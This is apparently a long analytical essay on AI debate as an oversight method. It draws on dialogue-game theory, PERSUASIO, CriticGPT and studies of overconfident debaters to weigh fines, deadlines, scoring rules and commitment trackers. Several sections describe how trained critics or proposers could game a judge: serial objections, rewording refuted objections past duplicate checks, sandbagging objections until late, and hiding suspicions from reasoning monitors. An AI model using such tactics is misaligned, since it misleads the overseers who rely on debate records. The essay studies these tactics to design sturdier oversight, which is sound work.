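Under Prakken's running score, a debater who merely refuses to concede loses, but a serial objector who speaks last can benefit. In his stricter protocols, the turn passes to whoever is behind, so the proposer would have a chance to answer. A fixed turn limit removes that chance. In AI debate, using the score to identify which objections still need checking would be safer than treating it as a verdict.

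These protocols also require every reply to be relevant, which in the strictest version means that an attack must change who is ahead. This rule stops a debater from attacking an argument that the other side has abandoned. It doesn't stop serial objections, because each new objection puts the proposer behind and so passes the test.

Prakken had a good reason not to ban new objections altogether. A reply can supply information that makes a better objection possible, and a debater who could respond only once to a given statement would be unable to raise it. For example, while explaining the lock, the proposer might mention that refunds don't use it. The critic should be able to object to that even though its original timing objection has failed.

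The main example in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) contains a legitimate change of objection. Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga says that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then objects that the car's maximum speed is very high, and Paul withdraws his claim. Olga never takes back what she said about the newspapers, so it remains among her commitments. A judge reading the record would see one objection that was answered and one that succeeded.

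Prakken's rules could also let the proposer reply to a bare objection in fewer words. When the critic says that the cache may be stale, the proposer can ask why. The objection is then out until the critic gives a reason. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the critic used all 150 of its words on ten objections, and the proposer had room for only three full answers. If a challenge takes five words, the proposer could challenge all ten objections with 50 words, and the critic would have no words left to defend them. A critic that expected this would raise fewer objections and save some words to support them.

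But the critic can use the same move. It can ask why the lock works, then question each reason it receives in turn. Prakken calls this filibustering and mentions two remedies. The parties can agree in advance on facts that neither may challenge, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger must argue against the statement it has questioned. He had warned in the 2005 paper that self-interested software agents "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing".

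### PERSUASIO

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) put rules of this kind into practice in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. Their platform, PERSUASIO, lets people and language models debate in ordinary sentences. A language model labels each sentence as one of six moves and updates the speakers' commitments. The moves and replies are adapted from Prakken's 2006 article.

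| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim something | Adds the claim | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede or ask a question |
| Ask why | None | Give reasons, make a supporting claim or retract |
| Give reasons ("since") | Adds the reasons | Ask why, concede or ask a question about any of the reasons |
| Ask for the other side's view | None | Claim it, claim the opposite or retract |
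| Concede | Adds the conceded claim | None |
| Retract | Removes the claim | None |

One speaker opens with a single claim, and the other argues against it. Each turn can have up to five sentences, and a speaker can return to an earlier point. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither has happened after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

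Robinson and colleagues collected 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 were between a person and a model, and 12 were between people. The human debaters were 13 computer science students. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: the plain model, a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and the same team with a database of political arguments.

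They ranked these 22 debaters in two ways. The first ranking used the results under the rules, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. For the second, crowdworkers compared pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the one in which a given speaker was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 comparisons, giving 9,702 judgements.

Crowdworkers ranked all nine versions of the models above every person for how persuasive they seemed. Under the rules, a student whom the crowdworkers had placed fifteenth came first, and people took five of the top ten places. The crowdworkers' favourite, GPT-4o with the team and the database, came thirteenth. The two rankings differed on the order of about 38% of pairs of debaters, while unrelated rankings would differ on about half.

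Robinson and colleagues call success under the rules "logical persuasiveness" and conclude that the models are better at rhetoric than at rigorous argument. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody checked the arguments for validity and a debater lost only by making a move that the system classified as giving up. As they acknowledge, some models may concede more readily than others. A serial objector that never concedes will at least draw. They don't report how many debates were draws, so we can't tell whether a debater in the middle of the ranking won and lost equally often or mostly drew.

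The results do show that impressing a reader for four turns is different from getting an opponent to concede. Neither is quite what AI debate needs. Prakken distinguishes pure persuasion, where the outcome depends on what the parties finally accept, from disputes that a third party decides. A judge in AI debate must be able to rule against a debater that will not concede, just as a court can convict a defendant who still maintains his innocence.

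PERSUASIO also gives some idea of how accurate an automatic record would be. Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling on 60 sentences, ten for each kind of move. The three models labelled roughly two-thirds of the sentences correctly, and their macro-F1 scores, which weigh all six kinds equally, were about 0.60 to 0.62. Many of the errors came from confusing requests for reasons with neutral questions. When the researchers left out the requests for reasons, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78.

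Confusing these two moves can change who has to prove what. If the critic's question about refunds is a request for reasons, the proposer must show that refunds use the lock, rather than just say so, as they could in answer to a neutral question. A debate of 40 turns can contain 200 sentences, so a tracker this inaccurate could make dozens of mistakes in one record, though many wouldn't affect the result. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better, but someone would need to measure it.

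### Treating silence as a concession

Judges in policy debate, a competitive format common in American schools and universities, have long kept a handwritten record called a *flow*. They write each speech in its own column, with each answer next to the argument it addresses, so a gap in a row shows that a debater skipped an argument. By convention, a skipped, or "dropped", argument counts as conceded.

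This rule prevents a debater from ignoring a damaging point. But it also rewards raising more points than the opponent can answer, which is why many policy debaters speak extremely fast. In the example where only three of ten objections get a full reply, a strict judge would treat the other seven as conceded, and the sound answer would always lose.

The philosopher Jim Mackenzie's 1979 dialogue system has a milder version. As Prakken explains, a claim in this system commits the listener as well as the speaker, but the listener can end the commitment just by challenging the claim. So a proposer that stays silent is held to the claim, but it can avoid this by asking why, which takes only a few words.

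A debater may also skip an objection because it is irrelevant or because no turns are left. The proposer's silence is therefore weak evidence about whether the program loses money, and the manager would do better to treat a dropped objection as open and have someone check it.

### Debaters seldom notice that they are losing

Both the resignation rule in the 2018 game and the concession rule in PERSUASIO rely on debaters recognising when they have lost. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested how well models do this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, using rules modelled on competitive debate. Debaters had to quote the exact claim they were rebutting, and the judging criteria included keeping track of dropped arguments.

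Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After each speech, the debater privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so these bets should average 50. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence.

Models were overconfident even when they knew that their opponent was equally capable. When they debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was 50%, it still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

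Part of the increase may come from when the models placed their bets. Both sides wrote at the same time, so each debater had just finished a new speech and hadn't yet seen its opponent's speech for that round. An average of 83.3% is still too high, because a well-calibrated debater would expect its opponent's speech to be good too. However, all the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they were arguing for positions that Prasad and Nguyen had assigned, so some may have been staying in character when they bet.

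Prasad and Nguyen didn't run the same debates without the quotation rule and the attention to dropped arguments, so the experiment can't show whether those rules increased or reduced overconfidence. It does show that a debater can answer its opponent point by point and still overestimate its chances of winning. A critic that overrates its position may therefore keep objecting because it expects the next objection to succeed, and not as a deliberate tactic. In either case, someone other than the debater should decide when an objection has failed.

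### Recognising an evasive answer

The tracker must also work out what a debater has committed itself to when its answers are evasive. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) studied this problem in courtroom cross-examinations from three American criminal cases, including the trials of O.J. Simpson and the executives of Enron. Three people with linguistic expertise labelled about 800 turns. For each answer, they noted whether it was relevant, clear and believable, whether it contradicted the witness's earlier statements, and whether it committed the witness to something helpful, harmful or neutral, or to nothing.

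Zheng and colleagues gave twelve language models the same instructions and measured their agreement with people on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On average, the models scored 0.80 for whether an answer was relevant and 0.52 for whether it was clear, about the same as people's agreement with one another. The relevance score is high partly because most answers were relevant. But for the kind of commitment an answer made, the models scored only 0.14, compared with 0.59 between people.

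The defence called one witness as an expert on police coercion. When asked how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert, he said that in one case a court had rejected "a line of testimony to which my testimony would have been foundational". The human reading is that he reluctantly admitted to a rejection. One model's output began with that reading, went back and forth on whether he was limiting the damage, and ended with the conclusion that the answer had helped him. This conclusion confused his attempt to soften the admission with the effect of making it.

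Such a tracker could probably alert the manager to an irrelevant answer from the proposer, but it would be much less reliable at detecting a roundabout concession. Giving a model more room to reason didn't generally help, and the reasoning versions were often worse at recognising how an answer had damaged the witness's position. Most models also failed to spot self-contradictions reliably, but the transcripts contained very few, and people often missed them too.

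These results may not carry over directly to AI debate. Deciding whether an admission hurts a witness requires understanding the whole case, while a tracker mainly has to write down what the debater admitted. The models were also small or are now old. But the witnesses were not trying to fool a language model, and a trained debater might learn to.

### How a debater could defeat the record

The critic could reword an objection that has already failed. PERSUASIO checks for duplicates by using a language model to judge whether a statement is already in the speaker's commitments or "semantically similar" to one of them, and discards it if so. Robinson and colleagues measured the accuracy of the move labels but not of this check, which can miss duplicates or treat different objections as the same. For example, "Two transfers may overwrite each other" and "the account update has a race condition"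 may describe the same fault. If the tracker misses this, it records a refuted objection as new. "The program reads stale balances" and "the program writes stale balances" are worded alike but describe different faults, and merging them could hide a real one.

A critic would have many chances to get past such a check. If the tracker mistakes one rewording in twenty for a new objection, a critic that rewords an old objection five times has a 23% chance of getting at least one version past it. Training would then favour whatever wording got through.

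*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) describes a debate system in which a judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including how much it adds to the discussion. Repetition and paraphrase get low marks. This makes sense for models trying to reach the right answer together, but if a critic's reward depended on this score, it would encourage serial objections, because a serial objector keeps raising new points.

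The critic could also split one objection into several. The timing fault might become separate faults in deposits, withdrawals and refunds, filling three rows with a single complaint. The tracker can use the column for what would settle each objection to group those that the same check would settle. If all three kinds of transfer go through one lock, checking that lock is enough. But refunds might bypass the lock, so the tracker shouldn't group the rows until someone confirms that refunds use it too. The proposer can also divide an easy answer into ten small successes, so a judge who goes by the number of entries is easy to mislead.

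A vague objection is harder to deal with because the critic can choose its meaning later. "The balance handling looks unreliable" could refer to timing, rounding or the cache. The tracker could leave the test blank, and the judge could give the objection no weight until the critic supplies one. Questioning a saved copy of the critic might also reveal what it meant. But an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument may be unable to be more precise, and giving its objection no weight would treat it as though it had none.

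The record could also discourage honest correction. If the judge penalizes a withdrawn objection as much as a refuted one, a critic that notices its own mistake may do better to say nothing, since the mistake might go unnoticed. PERSUASIO's multi-agent debaters had a similar incentive because their prompt ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. Even without a formal penalty, a list of withdrawn objections could increase the distrust that judges seem to develop after false alarms.

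One solution is to record when and why a debater changed its position. *Beyond Answer Sharing* says a debater that changes its position should identify the error it has corrected. The tracker could apply the same standard to withdrawals, and mark separately those that the critic made before the proposer had replied. Withdrawals should probably carry some penalty, though, or a critic could raise ten alarming possibilities, withdraw nine and still leave the judge uneasy about the program.

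The tracker's mistakes may be the most serious weakness. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model rules on every challenge and its rebuttal. This adjudicator makes no arguments, holds no position and cannot see the personas given to the debaters, so it has less reason to favour one of them. But if it can't follow the code, it will still mark the wrong objections as answered, and a mistake may look more authoritative in a tidy table than in a transcript.

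Software faults can also corrupt the record without anyone noticing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of AI judges debated their verdicts. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it entered "A", and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Pairing a small model with a much stronger one appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 31.7 percentage points. But the experimenters hadn't saved the original responses or recorded which ones the program couldn't read, so nobody could tell how much of the change came from the debate. A debate tracker should therefore keep the original text and mark unreadable replies as unreadable, since an objection could otherwise be recorded as "answered" by default.

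No published study appears to have tested a record like this against debaters trained to win. Robinson and colleagues and Prasad and Nguyen used models that hadn't been trained for their debates. In the 2026 training experiments, most critics spoke only once, so there would have been little to track. Good results with untrained debaters wouldn't show that the record works with trained ones, because a debater could learn during training to exploit a tracker's mistakes, just as it can learn to exploit a judge's.

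## Limits and charges on new objections

A record shows the judge that a critic has changed its objection, but the critic still faces no penalty for the change. Instructing the critic not to do this won't work, since Kenton and colleagues found that a critic's reward overrode its instructions. Designers could instead set a deadline after which the judge ignores new objections, or penalize the critic for each new objection. Any such deadline or penalty would also silence some critics who are right.

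### A ban on new arguments in rebuttals

American policy debate has had a deadline of this kind for decades. An affirmative team of two supports a proposal, and a negative team of two opposes it. In high-school rounds, each speaker gives an eight-minute *constructive* speech and later a five-minute *rebuttal*. Debaters present their arguments in the constructive speeches. In rebuttals, they may keep disputing those arguments but may not add new ones, and judges are supposed to ignore any they do add.

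The affirmative speaks first, and the order flips at the first rebuttal so that it also speaks last. Having the last word makes up for having to prove its case. But the flip also puts the negative's second constructive and first rebuttal back to back, so the affirmative has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of negative speeches.

In May 2026, a former policy debater who had seen the Qwen team present its work proposed using this structure in AI debate, perhaps with a token budget for each speech instead of a time limit. The back-stabbing critic, which agreed with a solution and then denounced it in its final statement, would have broken the rule. The payments critic would also have broken it if it had used its constructive speeches to discuss timing and rounding and first mentioned the stale cache in a rebuttal.

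A critic can evade the ban in at least two ways. It can save ten objections for the last constructive speech, so the proposer has only its shorter rebuttals to answer them. Or it can say early on that "the balance handling looks unreliable" and later present the stale cache as a development of that point. The judge can reject the later objection only with a record of what each objection originally meant.

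The ban also works poorly in recursive debate, where each round splits a claim into sub-claims that nobody had stated before, so any objection to them has to be new. Policy debaters can put their whole case into the constructive speeches, but the theory of AI debate is mostly about arguments too large for that.

Experienced debaters who replied to the proposal thought that we can learn more from human formats about how debate fails than about how to fix it. Policy debaters respond to time limits by reading aloud at around 300 words a minute, and speakers in other formats misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. Models trained under a token budget would probably find other tricks. That is a good reason to test the ban during training, which nobody appears to have done, but it isn't evidence that the ban would fail.

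One reply suggested a narrower rule, under which a debater must make an argument either in its first speech or in direct response to something new. If the proposer mentions, while explaining the lock, that refunds don't use it, the critic may object to that at any stage. The critic may not bring up the cache late, because it could have read that code at the start. This rule seems clearly better than a flat ban because it protects a critic that learns something from a reply, but it still shuts out a critic that had all the code and needed longer to understand it.

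### Declaring every objection at the start

A stricter version would make the critic list all its objections before the proposer answers any of them. The critic could not then wait to see which objections fail before choosing new ones, and the judge could draw conclusions from what the list leaves out. Similarly, in Barnes and colleagues' recursive debates, if a debate stopped early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was to assume there were no other obvious objections she would probably have accepted.

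Without a limit on the list, though, a critic will include every objection it might need, and the proposer again has to answer ten objections with room for three replies. A cap of three would force the critic to choose, and refuting its three best objections would be fairly strong evidence for the answer. The cap works much better for a critic that can think privately first than for one that thinks aloud, like Arcadia Alignment's, which might use all three objections on flaws that don't exist.

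A reader of Barnes and Christiano's update suggested something similar for arguments. Each debater would write out a detailed case at the start, and the other could quote any unsupported sentence and ask for the sentences that support it. Barnes agreed that this works, but only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. A case for a small change to the payments program might well be that short, but debate was meant to handle much bigger arguments.

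### Simultaneous closing statements

The Qwen team suggested having both debaters write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither sees the other's. Barnes and colleagues had already made their debaters write simultaneously, partly because they worried that going first or last could give a debater an advantage. Elasky and colleagues also used simultaneous speeches.

Simultaneous closing statements stop a critic from tailoring its final attack to the proposer's closing, but they do not let the proposer answer that attack. A critic could still agree throughout the debate and then denounce the solution in its closing statement, while the proposer, having seen only agreement, used its own closing to say something else. Simultaneous closings therefore also need a ban on new arguments.

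Even with the ban, an honest critic is at a disadvantage, because nobody can correct the proposer's closing statement if it misquotes the critic or says that the judge has already checked the refunds when she hasn't.

### Looping and recursion payments

In recursive debates, a dishonest debater can also avoid losing by stalling. When Barnes and Christiano let a random draw decide which debater's choice of topic to follow, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question. Suppose the honest debater needs five choices in a row to reach a claim the judge can check, and the dishonest debater cancels all progress whenever it gets to choose. If a fair coin decides each round, the debate lasts 62 rounds on average. If the honest debater needs ten choices in a row, the average rises to 2,046 rounds.

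Barnes and Christiano added a small penalty for choosing, which is deducted from the debater's score. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to accept the deduction.

- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, that debater pays and chooses the next claim.
- If both are willing, a random draw decides which of them does.

A debater with a good argument can accept these charges, because they lead to a claim it will win. A debater that is only arguing in circles is charged every time and gains nothing. If it stops accepting the charges, its claim remains in dispute, and the judge has no reason to trust a claim that the debater won't accept a charge to defend.

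The charge has to be very small. In the prime-counting game, the honest debater needs twenty halvings to reach a single number. A charge of 0.02 per choice would deduct 0.40 from a win worth 1, and a charge of 0.05 would cancel the win entirely. The rule therefore harms a critic whose sound objection takes many steps to demonstrate.

But a charge that small hardly affects serial objections. The payments critic moves from timing to rounding to the cache, and at 0.02 per choice it loses 0.06. It never repeats a question, so it isn't looping, and each new objection is worth raising if it has more than a 2% chance of winning the debate. To deter the critic, the designer has to charge for objections that fail.

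### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a critic gains *g* if the judge upholds its objection and pays a fine *f* if the objection fails. Staying silent earns nothing. If the critic has a chance *p* of success, its average reward for speaking is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

This is positive when *p*(*f* + *g*) is greater than *f*, so the critic should speak only if

*p* > *f*/(*f* + *g*).

With a gain of 1, the fine sets the following bar.

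| Fine for a failed objection | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above zero |
| 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |

The first row describes the serial objector, for whom any objection is worth trying. The gain and the fine both have to be measured against what the critic gets for staying silent. If a critic loses the debate whether it stays silent or is refuted, there is no fine for being refuted, so the rules must let a refuted critic score lower than an ordinary loss. Kenton and colleagues' limit on the length of critiques works a little like a fine, since words used on a bad objection can't be used on a good one.

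A flat fine does not get stricter as objections accumulate. After nine failed objections, the critic cannot recover those fines whatever it does, so a tenth still needs only a 20% chance of success to be worth raising. Designers could make the fine rise instead. If it starts at 0.10 and doubles after each failure, the required chance of success goes from 9% to 17%, then 29%, then 44%. A rising fine is a numerical way of asking a critic with a bad record for better evidence. It would be especially hard on a critic that thinks aloud and finds the real fault on its fourth attempt, unless the fine is smaller for an objection withdrawn before the proposer replies than for one that is refuted.

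The Qwen team proposed a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. The proposer would need a turn after every objection, including any in the critic's closing statement. The proposer would also have a strong incentive to call every objection spurious, even valid ones. A critic who reports a real but subtle fault could then be penalized. The team was unsure whether such patches would lead to a robust protocol or just to a series of subtler failures.

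### Fines and a judge who can be fooled

Here *p* is the chance that the judge upholds the objection, and a critic trained to win will learn to estimate only that. It differs from the chance that the objection is true whenever the judge makes mistakes, as in this table of made-up cases.

| Objection | Chance the judge upholds it | Fine of 0.25 | Fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a failing test | 90% | Worth raising | Worth raising |
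| False, but sounds expert | 30% | Worth raising | Not worth raising |
| True, but very hard to explain | 15% | Not worth raising | Not worth raising |
| False, and easy to check | 5% | Not worth raising | Not worth raising |

A fine of 0.25 removes the weak objections, which were doing little harm, but it also removes the subtle true one and leaves the plausible false one. The false objection may even become more convincing, because a manager who knows the critic risked a fine will assume the critic had good grounds. Raising the fine to 1 removes it in this example, but not if the judge falls for it 60% of the time. With Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which accepted invented quotations, many false objections would have survived the fine for the same reason.

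It would help if the fine depended partly on something other than the judge's opinion. Suppose that engineers properly investigate one in ten of the objections the judge has upheld, and that a critic caught with a false one forfeits its gain and is fined 4. The expert-sounding falsehood then earns 0.3 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) − 0.7 × 0.25, or −0.025 on average, so it is no longer worth raising. A critic whose objection is true loses nothing from the investigation. This seems the best way to use a fine for software, where engineers can run tests. It does not help with the subtle true objection, and it may be impossible to investigate something like a research plan this way.

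Some evidence suggests that a second check is useful. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to find errors in mathematical proofs and a second step, called meta-verification, that checks the errors the model reports. The developers found that this step substantially reduced the number of invented errors.

### A 15% suspicion of a grave fault

Suppose the payments critic thinks there is a 15% chance that a stale cache could wipe out customers' balances, and the judge will uphold the objection exactly when the fault is real. If an upheld objection earns 1 point and a rejected one is fined 0.25, the critic's expected score from objecting is 0.15 − 0.85 × 0.25, or about −0.06, so it stays silent.

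This is a bad result for the company. If the fault would cost $1 million and an engineer could check the cache for $10,000, the check is worth making whenever the probability of the fault is above 1%. A critic with the same suspicion about twenty programs would keep quiet about all of them, even though three would have the fault on average.

By the same formula, the fine should have been about 0.01 to put the bar at 1%. For a fault that would cost only $20,000, the check pays for itself when the objection has a 50% chance of being correct, so a fine of 1 is right. The fine should therefore depend on how much harm the alleged fault would do compared with the cost of checking it. The manager would have to sort faults into categories on this basis and set the fine for each before the debate. A critic that could choose its own category would exaggerate minor faults to get a lower fine.

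Elasky and colleagues give a reason to keep fines low in training too. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the proposer learns that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas when the judge rejects a correct one, the proposer only misses a reward. This argument holds for occasional mistakes, but the proposer learns very little from a judge who rejects nearly everything.

A critic could also state a probability, such as 15%, and be scored on its accuracy. Barnes and Christiano introduced this kind of scoring because picking the better answer rewarded overconfidence. If the honest debater says that something is 98% likely and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest one looks better 98% of the time. They used a *proper scoring rule*, under which a debater does best on average by stating the probability it really believes. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the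 actual outcome divided by the probability its opponent gave. In the example, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 in 98% of cases and loses 5.3 in the rest, for an average loss of about 0.09.

In the cache example, the proposer puts the chance of a fault at 1%, but the true chance is 15%. The rule then gives the critic these scores.

| Critic's stated chance of a fault | Score if the fault is real | Score if it isn't | Average |
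|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 2.71 | −0.15 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 3.91 | −0.68 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 4.50 | −2.29 | −1.27 |

The critic now does best by reporting its suspicion at its actual strength, and it can expect a much lower score if it claims 90% on a weak suspicion. It also gains nothing by raising remote possibilities, as long as the proposer has already given them sensible odds. This suits an honest critic much better than a fine does. However, someone has to find out whether the fault is real, at least in a random sample of cases. If the judge's opinion is used to settle that instead, the critic will report its chance of persuading her.

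### Faults found and faults invented

Researchers who train critics encountered this trade-off before anyone applied penalties to debate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one and then rated several critiques of the result. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly. It caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program.

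The human reviewers, however, invented far fewer bugs and made fewer petty complaints. Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore had their system generate 28 candidate critiques and choose among them by predicted human rating plus an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised. Lowering the bonus has the same effect as penalising the critic for every claim. The four bonus values they tried produced critiques that criticised between two and five passages on average. The longer critiques were more thorough but contained more spurious claims.

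The researchers did not know which setting was best for training, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process at each one. Teaming contractors with CriticGPT worked better than any setting. The contractors started from the model's critique and edited it, often by deleting comments, and the teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone while inventing fewer. A person who checks the claims can therefore reduce invented bugs without missing more real ones, whereas a charge per claim reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

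These critics were not trying to defeat anyone, and the programs were short. McAleese and colleagues note that bugs in real software may be spread over many lines and be hard to explain. A penalty decided by the judge would do the most damage in those cases.

Later work confirms that rewards can move the bar. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) normally gave a critic the same reward for recognising a right answer as for recognising a wrong one. It also tried rewards of 0.8 for correctly calling an answer wrong, 0.6 for correctly calling one right, and nothing for a mistake. A critic that calls an answer wrong gives up its chance of the 0.6, so the 0.6 acts as the fine, and the formula predicts that the bar will fall from 50% to 0.6/1.4, or 43%. The critic's precision rose and its recall fell. That matches the prediction if both measures refer to the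 answers it passed as right, since a more suspicious critic passes fewer right answers, but a larger share of the answers it passes are right. However, the rewards were based on the true answers, so the critic could not gain by misleading a judge.

A critic that makes more claims doesn't always find more flaws. The critic in *VeriPhy* (2026) looks for physical errors in video clips, using written lessons from earlier clips. Without lessons, it made 9.5 claims per clip and found 340 of 502 known flaws. With eight lessons, it made 15.1 claims per clip and found 375. With 33 lessons, it made 16.7 claims per clip and still found 375, because it found 36 flaws it had missed with eight lessons but missed 36 it had found. A small charge per claim might have removed the additional claims without reducing the number of flaws found, although these counts don't show how many of those claims were false.

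Another idea is to leave out the judge and reward the critic when its objection leads to a better answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested several such rewards on school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. None was enough to train a satisfactory critic. A reward used in debate could likewise be hard to game but still teach the critic too little about which answers are wrong.

OpenAI has since deployed a successor to CriticGPT. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated code review as a response to AI systems that write more code than people can check. According to ZenML's summary of that work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI preferred missing some faults to raising false alarms, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that is often wrong. Inside the company, authors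 changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reported that 80% of reactions were positive, but warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

The 52.7% figure, like *p*, measures persuasion rather than accuracy, since an author may change sound code to be safe or ignore a real fault. It is also an average, so it is little help in judging the comments the reviewer is least sure of, which are the ones a fine affects. OpenAI's choice makes sense for a tool that comments on every change a developer makes, but a manager approving code that moves money should want a critic that comments more readily.

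### An exception for newly discovered evidence

Courts also set deadlines and allow exceptions to them. An American federal court can reopen a civil judgment if a party brings new evidence within a year. The party must show that it could not have found the evidence in time even with reasonable diligence, and courts generally also require that the evidence would probably change the outcome.

In AI debate, the equivalent rule would let a critic raise a late objection if it could not reasonably have done so earlier, if the fault would reverse the verdict, and if the objection comes with something the judge can check. The proposer would be allowed to reply. For example, the critic could submit a test that finished running after the deadline and showed 40 dollars missing, but not a bare question such as "Have you considered the cache?"

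The exception's diligence requirement is difficult to apply. A witness may turn up after a trial, but the critic had the payments program from the beginning and only came to understand it later. Read strictly, the exception would cover only new test results and new statements by the proposer, while a loose reading would cover any objection the critic says it has just thought of.

A critic could exploit the loose version by delaying its tests until the proposer has used up its replies. The judge might look for signs of deliberate delay in the critic's hidden reasoning, or ask a copy saved before the deadline to list every fault it suspects. Either check could expose an untrained critic. But if training penalizes a critic for what its reasoning reveals, it may learn to keep its suspicions out of that reasoning, and a saved copy would have the same incentive to hide them. The proposer could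 also abuse the exception, by pretending to discover the nightly repair job after its other explanations have failed.

Separating the critic's reward from the manager's decision would remove much of the temptation to hold objections back. After the deadline, a new objection could no longer win the debate, but a failing test would still stop the program from going live until an engineer had looked at it. The critic would gain nothing by waiting, and if the engineer confirmed the fault, it could receive a small reward, well below the value of a win. Developers can set a strict deadline in training because they discard the critique afterward, so a fault found too late only makes one reward slightly wrong.
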